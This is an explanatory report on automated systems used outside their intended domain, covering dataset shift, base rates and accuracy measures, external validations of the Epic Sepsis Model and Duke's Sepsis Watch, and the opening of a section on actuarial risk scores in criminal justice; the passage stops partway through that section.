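# AI Systems and Automated Rules Used Outside Their Intended Domain: Cases, Detection and Remedies

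## What it means to use a system outside its intended domain

Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and websites use automated systems to sort people and cases. Developers design each system for particular people, records and tasks. When an institution uses it for other people or another task, it still produces answers in the same format and with the same apparent confidence, whether or not they are still reliable. In a well-known early case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited several commercial products in 2018 that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found error rates below 1% for light-skinned men and as high as 35% for dark-skinned women. The test collections that developers commonly used held mostly light-skinned faces, as Groh notes in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022), so a product could score very well on them and still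 perform poorly for a large part of the public.

A trained model learns its behaviour from examples, and its intended domain is the population, inputs, task and purpose for which its developers trained and tested it. Engineers of self-driving vehicles formalise this idea as the operational design domain, which describes the environment and the system that their safety claims cover. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can assume those claims hold outside that domain. Their example is a road sign detector for the European market, which has Chinese signs outside its domain. The detector may also never have learned a rare European sign, even though the sign is inside the domain, if only a few training photographs show it. An institution can therefore keep a model within its intended domain and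 still use it on inputs for which it doesn't work.

Groh lists questions that specify a domain: what the task is, who it is for, when and where it takes place, why people do it, what interventions might alter the data, and how people measure success. If nobody can answer them, it is unclear which uses a good test result should apply to.

A written rule has no training sample, so its intended domain is the range of situations its writers had in mind, which they may never have written down. For example, the Dementia DataHub, a public website with dementia figures for every US state and county, counts a person as a likely case if at least one insurance claim in a three-year period carries a diagnosis code from a fixed list. This works if people with dementia see a doctor who recognises the disease and records it, but this assumption isn't written in the code list. Similarly, the income-averaging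 rule behind Australia's Robodebt scheme gave correct results only for people whose pay was steady.

### Context collapse and neighbouring terms

The phrase "context collapse" comes from the study of media. In *No Sense of Place* (1985), Joshua Meyrowitz argued that radio and television had merged social situations that people used to keep apart. For example, the Black Power advocate Stokely Carmichael spoke in one style to Black audiences and in another to white ones. Television reached both at once, so he had to pick one style. He chose the one he used with Black audiences and alienated white viewers. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, applied the idea to Twitter, where a single post may reach friends, employers and parents together. They asked users whom they had in mind when they wrote, and 181 replied. Some coped by avoiding any subject that might upset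 the most sensitive reader they could imagine.

For automated systems, context collapse means treating cases from a new setting as if they came from the setting the system was built for. Both senses of the term involve losing a distinction between settings, but people can notice the loss. Carmichael knew he had two audiences, and a Twitter user can keep quiet. A scoring model returns a score for any record in the right format, even one from a setting the model wasn't built for.

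The phrase "context collapse" has two other current uses that are easy to confuse with this one. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 15 professionals who use generative AI at work, applies it to the way a user's separate projects and roles run together in the data that such tools gather. In work on language-model agents, it means the loss of detail when a model rewrites its own notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent's notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122 in a single step, while its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%.

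Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) described the "portability trap" as one of five traps in work on fairness in machine learning. Designers fall into it when they assume that a tool made for one social setting will fit another. They attribute all five traps to overlooking how closely a technology and its social surroundings depend on each other. Groh's similar concept of "context shift" refers to meaningful changes in who collects data, from whom, and under what conditions. Groh introduced the term because, in Groh's view, the statistical vocabulary of "distribution shift" describes a symptom but not its cause.

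### Three kinds of shift

The statistical vocabulary is still useful, because it separates failures that look alike from outside. Let X stand for what the system receives about a case, such as a patient's vital signs or the words of a message. Let Y stand for the fact its users want to know, such as whether the patient has an infection. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two in a given setting. It factors in two ways:

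P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Here P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome given the input. P(Y) is the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. P(X | Y) is how common each kind of input is among cases with a given outcome.

Training fits a model to one joint distribution of inputs and outputs, P(X, Y). A developer takes n examples and looks for the function f with the smallest average error on them, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how wrong each prediction is. With enough examples, this average approaches the expected error in the setting that supplied them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states that this reasoning requires P(X, Y) to be the same in training and in use. Testing on held-back examples from the original source does not remove that requirement, because those examples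 come from the same distribution.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, a bank might build a credit model on city applicants and then use it in a farming district, where many more applicants have seasonal income but each is as likely to repay as a city applicant with the same file. The shift would do no harm if the model had learned P(Y | X) perfectly for every possible file. But real models are weakest where they had few training examples, and they often rely on shortcuts. Groh cites the standard example of a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which may misidentify a cow on a beach.

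**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed. It occurs, for example, when a specialist clinic's screening tool moves to a general practice, where the disease is much rarer but patients who have it show the same signs. This definition, which Hodge and colleagues use, separates label shift from covariate shift. Groh instead defines "prior probability shift" as a change in P(Y) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. That requires P(X) to change too, so it is a case of covariate shift.

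**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), which happens when the same input goes with a different outcome than before or the outcome label changes meaning. Diagnosis codes are a well-documented example. *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia* (Spoto, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined about 3 million hospital stays by 1.8 million patients in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The share of these patients who had ever received an Alzheimer's code in hospital ranged from 42.1% in one state to 59.3% in another. For vascular dementia, the range was 6.4% to 15.8%. Over successive stays, patients tended to move from specific codes to vague ones such as "unspecified dementia". The paper attributes much of the variation to local habits of diagnosis and record-keeping, but hospital claims alone cannot confirm this, because regions may also differ in how common dementia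 is and which types people have.

Two other studies narrow the gap. Julie Bynum's team at the University of Michigan, in *Regional variation in diagnostic intensity of dementia among older U.S. adults* (2024), compared the number of new diagnoses in each hospital region with the number expected from its population and risk factors. A person's chance of a diagnosis still varied about twofold depending on where they lived. Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition*, checked the DataHub's rule against cognitive tests from a national survey for 7,901 people. In the group of states around Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the rule identified 60% of dementia cases, compared with 36% in the Pacific states. The regional differences just miss the usual 5% standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the survey's classification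 of who has dementia is itself an estimate from an algorithm. Still, the direction of the differences agrees with the other two studies.

A short calculation shows why this is concept shift. Suppose that 12% of older people in both regions have dementia, which is about the survey's national estimate, and that the rule wrongly marks 3% of the others as having it. Then a person with no dementia code has about a 5% chance of having dementia in the first region and about an 8% chance in the second, so the same record corresponds to a risk more than 50% higher in the second region. The problem is worse when developers use the codes as Y, the outcome to predict, because the model then learns partly who has dementia and partly who gets a diagnosis.

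Real cases usually mix the three kinds of shift, as Groh points out. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, someone ships a car designed for American roads to Britain, where the other vehicles, the weather and the road layout all differ. Separating the kinds of shift matters mainly because an institution can detect some sooner than others. It can compare the old and new inputs as soon as records arrive, but it can detect a change in P(Y | X) only after somebody learns the true outcomes.

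### Accuracy measures and the base rate

Most systems in this field produce a score, and the institution picks a **threshold** above which the score triggers an alert. At a given threshold, **sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags, and **specificity** is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The **false positive rate** is one minus specificity. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more non-cases.

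The staff who receive an alert need a different number, the **positive predictive value** (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. It depends on the base rate. Writing π for the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Suppose two hospitals each run the same system, with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.90, on 10,000 patients. The condition it detects affects 10% of patients at the first hospital and 2% at the second.

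| | First hospital (10%) | Second hospital (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 200 |
| of whom flagged | 600 | 120 |
| Patients without it | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| of whom flagged | 900 | 980 |
| All flagged | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| PPV | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The model is the same at both hospitals and the only change is label shift, but nurses at the first hospital see three false alarms for every two true ones, while nurses at the second see about eight for every true one. Overall accuracy, in the bottom row, is nevertheless higher at the second hospital, because it has more healthy patients and the system gets most of them right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide whenever a condition is uncommon. The dementia rule is 91% accurate nationally but finds only half the cases, and a rule that flagged no one would be about 88%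 accurate.

The **AUROC** is a common summary of a model's quality. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one case with one non-case, it ignores how many of each there are. The second hospital could therefore measure the same AUROC as the developer and still have its staff overwhelmed by false alarms.

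**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the software displays a 40% risk beside each flagged patient, it is well calibrated at the first hospital, where 40 in 100 flagged patients have the condition. At the second hospital only 11 in 100 do, so a doctor who relies on the displayed risk will overestimate the danger almost fourfold.

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, which may make the model look better than it would in practice. They stay fixed only as long as P(X | Y) does. In the dementia survey, the people the rule missed were younger and healthier than those it found, so a region with more early-stage patients would probably see lower sensitivity even if its doctors kept records in the same way. A developer's published sensitivity applies to a particular mix of mild and severe cases, and a new site may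 have a different mix.

### Why institutions are exposed

Institutions usually buy these systems rather than build them. The accuracy figures in the sales material come from the developer's sites and patients. One sepsis alert, adopted by hundreds of US hospitals, performed much worse in an outside test than in the developer's own figures. The buyer may know its own base rate, but it seldom knows enough about the original data to tell which of the other terms have changed.

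An adopter also learns outcomes late, or never. A lender does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. A hospital can see who received a diagnosis, but the dementia codes show that this is not the same as who was ill. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), a Massachusetts General Hospital research group's account of its own work, points out that the usual methods for adjusting a model to a new site need known outcomes from that site, which adopters often lack. The group is promoting its own remedy, but the dementia research supports this point. To learn how often one simple rule was right, Gianattasio and colleagues had to link insurance claims to a national survey that tests people's memory, and the algorithms they compared the rule against were themselves based on formal assessments of just 856 people.

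The number of decisions also matters, because an agency that runs a rule over its whole caseload has no expert checking each one. The professionals whom Moss and colleagues interviewed knew their fields and handled the AI's output themselves, so they could catch a poor answer and work around it. With the second hospital's figures, a system that screened a million people would wrongly flag 98,000 of them, all through the same error, before anyone had reviewed a case.

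## A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. But doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, so many hospitals run software that searches patients' records for warning signs. The most widely used is probably the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a large vendor, offers as part of its electronic health record software.

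The model uses a patient's age and other demographic details, existing diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. It produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each adult in the emergency department or in a hospital bed. The hospital chooses the threshold for an alert and decides who receives it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two county hospitals in Houston where doctors and nurses get a pop-up that interrupts their work when they open the chart of a patient whose score has reached 6. The alert prompts staff to consider whether the patient has sepsis, but it doesn't start any treatment.

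Epic released the first version in 2018 and a substantially different second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. These usage figures come from Epic, as reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

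### How version 1 works

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If p is the estimated chance of sepsis and x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Epic chose the weights β to fit records from three health systems. The "penalty" term keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't rely on chance patterns in the training records. It doesn't stop the model from relying on patterns that are real in those three systems but absent elsewhere. Every hospital that installs version 1 gets the same weights, even if its patients or record-keeping differ from those at the three systems.

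Antibiotic orders are among the model's inputs. They predict sepsis because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, but they raise the score only after the doctor has acted, when an alert adds little. They also make the model depend on local prescribing habits. In a hospital where doctors give antibiotics readily, an order is weaker evidence of sepsis than in one where they wait for test results, so P(Y | X) differs between the two. Kamran and colleagues tested how much version 1 depends on treatment that has already begun. When they counted only scores from before treatment started, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

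The outcome Epic trained the model to predict has a similar weakness. Epic took its cases from hospital stays billed as sepsis and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing practice varies between hospitals and even departments, just as dementia coding varies between regions. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed could also enter the training data as a patient without sepsis.

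### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

The first large outside test to attract wide attention came from the University of Michigan's hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

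At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients whom the model correctly flagged, so the alerts were less helpful than the PPV suggests. Only 183 flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

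Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Epic argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false positives. A higher threshold would have reduced false positives, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. It would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. Ostermayer and colleagues also describe 6 as the threshold that Epic itself recommends.

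The disagreement over what counts as sepsis is harder to settle. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", and its figures may well be right for that task. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, gives this reading some support. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

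Much of the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 may therefore come from differences in what each side measured. That doesn't vindicate the alert, because hospitals buy it to find patients whose sepsis their doctors have not yet recognised, and Epic's figures did not measure how well it does that.

### Version 1 at other hospitals

As at Michigan, Epic's sepsis model performed worse than the company reported when results from 11 sites were pooled. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside tests of Epic's predictive tools, including a readmission score. Three of the tests were of version 1 of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patient encounters at the 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's range.

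AUROC at single sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and almost all of this variation (99.7% by the usual heterogeneity statistic) reflects real differences between sites, not sampling error. A hospital could not tell from the pooled figure alone whether to expect a weak but usable ranking or something close to guessing. Nine of the 11 sites come from one study, and the other two tests both took place at Michigan, so the evidence is narrower than the number of patients suggests.

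That nine-hospital study examined why the model's performance varied between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Patel and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%, and 0.72 at each of two hospitals with rates below 5%.

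Label shift alone cannot produce this pattern, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged. The non-septic patients probably also differed between hospitals. Someone with advanced cancer may have a fast pulse, abnormal blood counts and low blood pressure without any infection, so sepsis is much harder for the model to detect at a hospital full of such patients than at one with mostly routine admissions. The researchers suggested that sepsis models might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, which also have less sepsis.

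Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in 2023 at the two Houston county hospitals. Unlike the patients in most earlier tests, those at the two hospitals are mainly Hispanic or Black and have low incomes. Within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers think racial differences between Houston's patients and Epic's training population "most likely" contributed, but they did not compare the alert's accuracy across racial groups. The timing fits at least as well with a model whose alerts depend on doctors acting first.

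### The alerts during COVID-19

The first wave of COVID-19 changed the patients inside hospitals within a few weeks, while version 1 of the model stayed the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how alerts changed at hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They lined up each hospital's records by the week of its first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

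Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them, or 9%, triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, the daily number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but the number triggering an alert had risen by 43% to 1,363, or 21% of patients. Two weeks later the share was 23%.

Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, and this explains part of the increase in the share but not all of it. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced about 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than the hospitals' usual ones or ill in a different way.

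The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported too many of them. It was using version 1 for live alerts again by the time it moved to version 2 in late 2024.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from their count how many of the extra alerts were false. Some may have met a formal definition of sepsis, since COVID-19 can cause organ failure. The researchers point out that even those alerts might not have been useful, because hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections. Encouragingly, staff can see a rise in alerts the same day, without establishing who had sepsis, and Michigan's nurses noticed this one unaided.

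### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic changed most of the design for version 2. It replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can, for example, give more weight to a high pulse when blood pressure is low. Epic also replaced the billing-based outcome with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition from 2016. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and a standard score of organ function worsens by at least two points. Hospitals can now also tune the model's parameters on their own past records before switching it on.

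Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large referral hospital that takes complicated cases. Emory, in Georgia, contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Ohio, contributed a public safety-net hospital. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

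| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

These results are much better than version 1's. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, so the comparison is fair. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its PPV was between 0.07 and 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. This time, Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, are in line with the external results.

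Results still differ a great deal between sites, in ways the base rate alone would not predict. MetroHealth's sepsis rate is less than half of Michigan's, which should mean more false alarms per true one, but its PPV is higher because the model wrongly flags 4% of non-septic patients there and 17% at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that version 2 detects infections present on arrival more easily than those that begin during a long stay. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases started in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. With only four health systems, the researchers could not separate this explanation from other differences between referral and community hospitals.

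The figures also omit some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If the researchers had counted those cases as missed, Michigan's sensitivity at a threshold of 14 would have been about 42% instead of 60%. An alert might have done little for people who were already ill on arrival, but a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" would probably assume the figure includes them.

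Version 2 was live during the study, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. Sepsis-3 counts a case only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so, so a false alarm could become a recorded case of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch from version 1, so the effect was probably small. However, all four systems had been using version 1's alerts, which may have distorted the earlier rates in the same way.

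### Copying another hospital's threshold

A hospital without the staff for its own study might reasonably look up the threshold a respected institution uses. At Michigan, the model catches 60% of sepsis cases only if the threshold is as low as 14. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, septic patients whose scores peak between 14 and 36 would no longer trigger an alert, and sensitivity would fall below 60%, perhaps far below. Staff would see few false alarms and might think the system was accurate.

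If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of its sepsis cases, and its nurses would also receive an alert for every non-septic patient who scores between 14 and 36. Wong, Currey and colleagues don't report how many such patients there are, but Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, and their results give a rough idea of how many false alarms a lower threshold adds. At a threshold with 60% sensitivity, the PPV there was 0.20, which works out at about 17,500 flagged encounters out of 198,494. A threshold of 9 raised sensitivity to 82% and the number flagged to about 42,000, finding roughly 1,300 more septic patients and producing about 23,000 more false alarms.

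The hospital could not have worked out the right threshold from its sepsis rate either. OHSU has the highest sepsis rate of the four systems and MetroHealth the lowest, but their thresholds are fairly close, at 29 and 35. Michigan's sepsis rate is between theirs, but its threshold is by far the lowest. A score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk. Each hospital's tuning also changes how the model turns a record into a score, so a 30 at one site and a 30 at another in effect come from two different models.

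Epic suggests a starting alert threshold of 25 for version 2. By the figures above, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. Epic recommends it only for a first evaluation, after which hospitals are supposed to set their own.

### How much local tuning contributes

It is unclear how much of version 2's improvement came from the tuning, because Epic changed the algorithm, the inputs and the outcome at the same time. All four systems had tuned the model, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not estimate how it would have performed without tuning.

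*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version at three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The study used 31,951 hospitalizations from late summer and autumn 2024, when staff did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned sites. At the suggested threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and PPV 14.5%.

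The PPVs suggest that tuning helps. Sepsis was about as common at Tufts (3.3%) as at Emory (3.5%) and Mass General Brigham (2.9%), where the tuned model reached PPVs of 0.25 and 0.20 at a similar sensitivity. But Michigan's tuned model reached only 0.13, even though sepsis was more common there. The hospitals differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to be conclusive, and none of the studies ran the tuned and untuned models side by side on the same patients at one hospital. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the new design accounts for a good part of the gain, and that tuning may reduce false alarms without making the model perform equally well at every hospital.

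Tuttle and colleagues also show that a single threshold can produce very different false alarm rates across age groups within one hospital system. Among patients without sepsis, the untuned model flagged fewer than 1% of those under 34 and 32% of those over 69. A hospital that serves a retirement community would therefore see many more false alarms than Tufts did with the same software and threshold.

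Their main point is that most researchers check only whether the model flagged a patient at any time before sepsis began, which gives one result per hospital stay. A nurse receives scores all day and needs to know whether a particular alert means that sepsis is coming soon. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem. With a four-hour horizon, staff at their sites would have to respond to between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case.

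The two teams disagree about the remedy. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely above chance. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the silence then covers the hours when a correct alert would have come. Their result comes from one hospital system and an untuned model, but a hospital that plans to silence alerts should still test the model with the silence in place.

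### Three definitions of sepsis on the same patients

Dutta and colleagues examined the question on which Epic and Michigan had disagreed. Mass General Brigham had trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own encounters, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome. The researchers then ran it silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024 and compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed to track sepsis in the population.

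| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research | Hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

The patients and the model are the same in every column, but the number of patients counted as septic varies by a factor of two and a half. This is a clear example of concept shift. Which definition suits the model best also depends on the measure of accuracy. Its AUROC is highest for SEP-1 because it ranks those patients very well, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are false by that definition because so few patients meet it. A hospital that bought the model to improve its Medicare quality figures would be using it for a purpose it wasn't trained for, and couldn't detect the mismatch from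 the AUROC.

An AUROC also depends on which patients the researchers include. Two thirds of the encounters in this study were emergency visits after which the patient went home. These patients raise the AUROC because they are mostly easy to tell from septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters. It is therefore risky to compare version 2's 0.82 at Michigan with the 0.63 from 2021, because the earlier study covered only admitted patients, while the later one also included emergency patients who were sent home.

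Dutta and colleagues conclude that version 2, unlike version 1, stays accurate when they count only scores from before doctors began to act. But in their own figures, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Version 2 may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

It is unclear whether any of this saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. In that study, by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. The study compared the periods before and after the introduction and identified sepsis cases by billing codes. If the alert led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if every patient's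 outcome had stayed the same.

### Sepsis Watch, a model that moved well

A sepsis model can be used at a new hospital without losing accuracy. Duke University built Sepsis Watch from its main hospital's 2014 and 2015 records and has used it in routine care since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in the order they arrive. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across Summa's four emergency departments, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 in Duke's own tests.

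The thresholds carried over as well. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the paper by Valan and colleagues, lists results for a range of thresholds on the model's scale from 0 to 1. At 0.6, sensitivity was between 82% and 91% at all four departments, and at 0.9 it was between 52% and 58%, so Summa could have used the same threshold everywhere. With sensitivity set at 60%, the PPV was between 0.16 and 0.24, about what the tuned version 2 achieved. Valan and colleagues describe no retraining on Summa's records.

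The clearest difference from version 1 is how the outcome, sepsis, was defined. Duke defined it by abnormal vital signs or blood counts, an order for a blood culture, and signs of organ damage, and Valan and colleagues used the same definition in Ohio. Of these criteria, only the blood culture order depends on a doctor's decision, and none depends on billing. The Michigan researchers, by contrast, evaluated version 1 against a definition that Epic had not used.

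The setting also stayed the same. Duke uses Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, and the test at Summa covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in one. The test therefore excluded the hard cases on which Epic's model did worst, such as infections that begin in the second week of a complicated stay. Emergency departments also see many patients in whom sepsis is easy to rule out. But the setting can't fully explain the result, because version 1 of Epic's model did much worse in emergency departments. It failed in Houston, and in a study that Dutta and colleagues cite, it reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.90 for version 2.

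Sepsis Watch also takes in the medications a patient has received, so the use of treatment data, which seems an obvious flaw in version 1, is a less clear difference between the two models. How heavily each model relies on these data may matter more, but neither Epic nor Duke has published a test that would allow a comparison. Valan and colleagues give some credit to Sepsis Watch's training data, in which 30% of patients were Black. At Summa, the model performed about equally well for Black and white patients, although the share of Black patients ranged from 2% to 30% across departments.

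This success calls for some caution, partly because most of the authors work at Duke, which built the model. Summa's four departments also belong to one organisation and probably share many habits of care and record-keeping, so a single threshold is more likely to work at all of them than across the four separate systems where Epic's was tested. The two years of data include the worst of the pandemic, but Valan and colleagues did not check whether accuracy dipped during the waves. An average over two years could hide a few weeks like those that led Michigan to pause its alerts.

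The test also used old records, so no doctor at Summa acted on a score. In live use, staff may treat a flagged patient who would never have developed sepsis, and it is then hard to tell from the record whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. Duke's team describes this feedback loop in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* and expects it to complicate any later retraining of their model, Sepsis Watch. They had also not yet shown that the model works outside the emergency department, even in other wards of their own hospital.

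## Risk scores applied to people they were not tested on: prisons and bail

Prisons and courts use risk scores to estimate who will commit another crime or miss a court date. A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient it flagged had sepsis, but prisons and courts may wait five or ten years for the outcome, and they never learn what someone they kept in custody would have done if released. A score that is wrong for one group of people can therefore stay in use for a long time before anyone can show the error.

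### How an actuarial score is made

An actuarial risk tool is a checklist with a table of past results. *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, by Lee, Hanson and Blais, describes a common one, Static-99R, which assesses men convicted of sexual offences. It has ten items, including the man's age at release, his earlier sex offences and whether any victim was a stranger. An assessor finds the answers in his file, gives each a fixed number of points and adds the points to get a total between −3 and 12.

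The total only ranks him against other men. To turn it into a probability, the assessor looks up how many earlier offenders with the same total offended again within, say, five years. Those offenders are the **reference group**, and the table built from their records is called the tool's norms. The table comes from a logistic regression with the total as its only input:

log(p / (1 − p)) = B₀ + B₁ × (score − 2)

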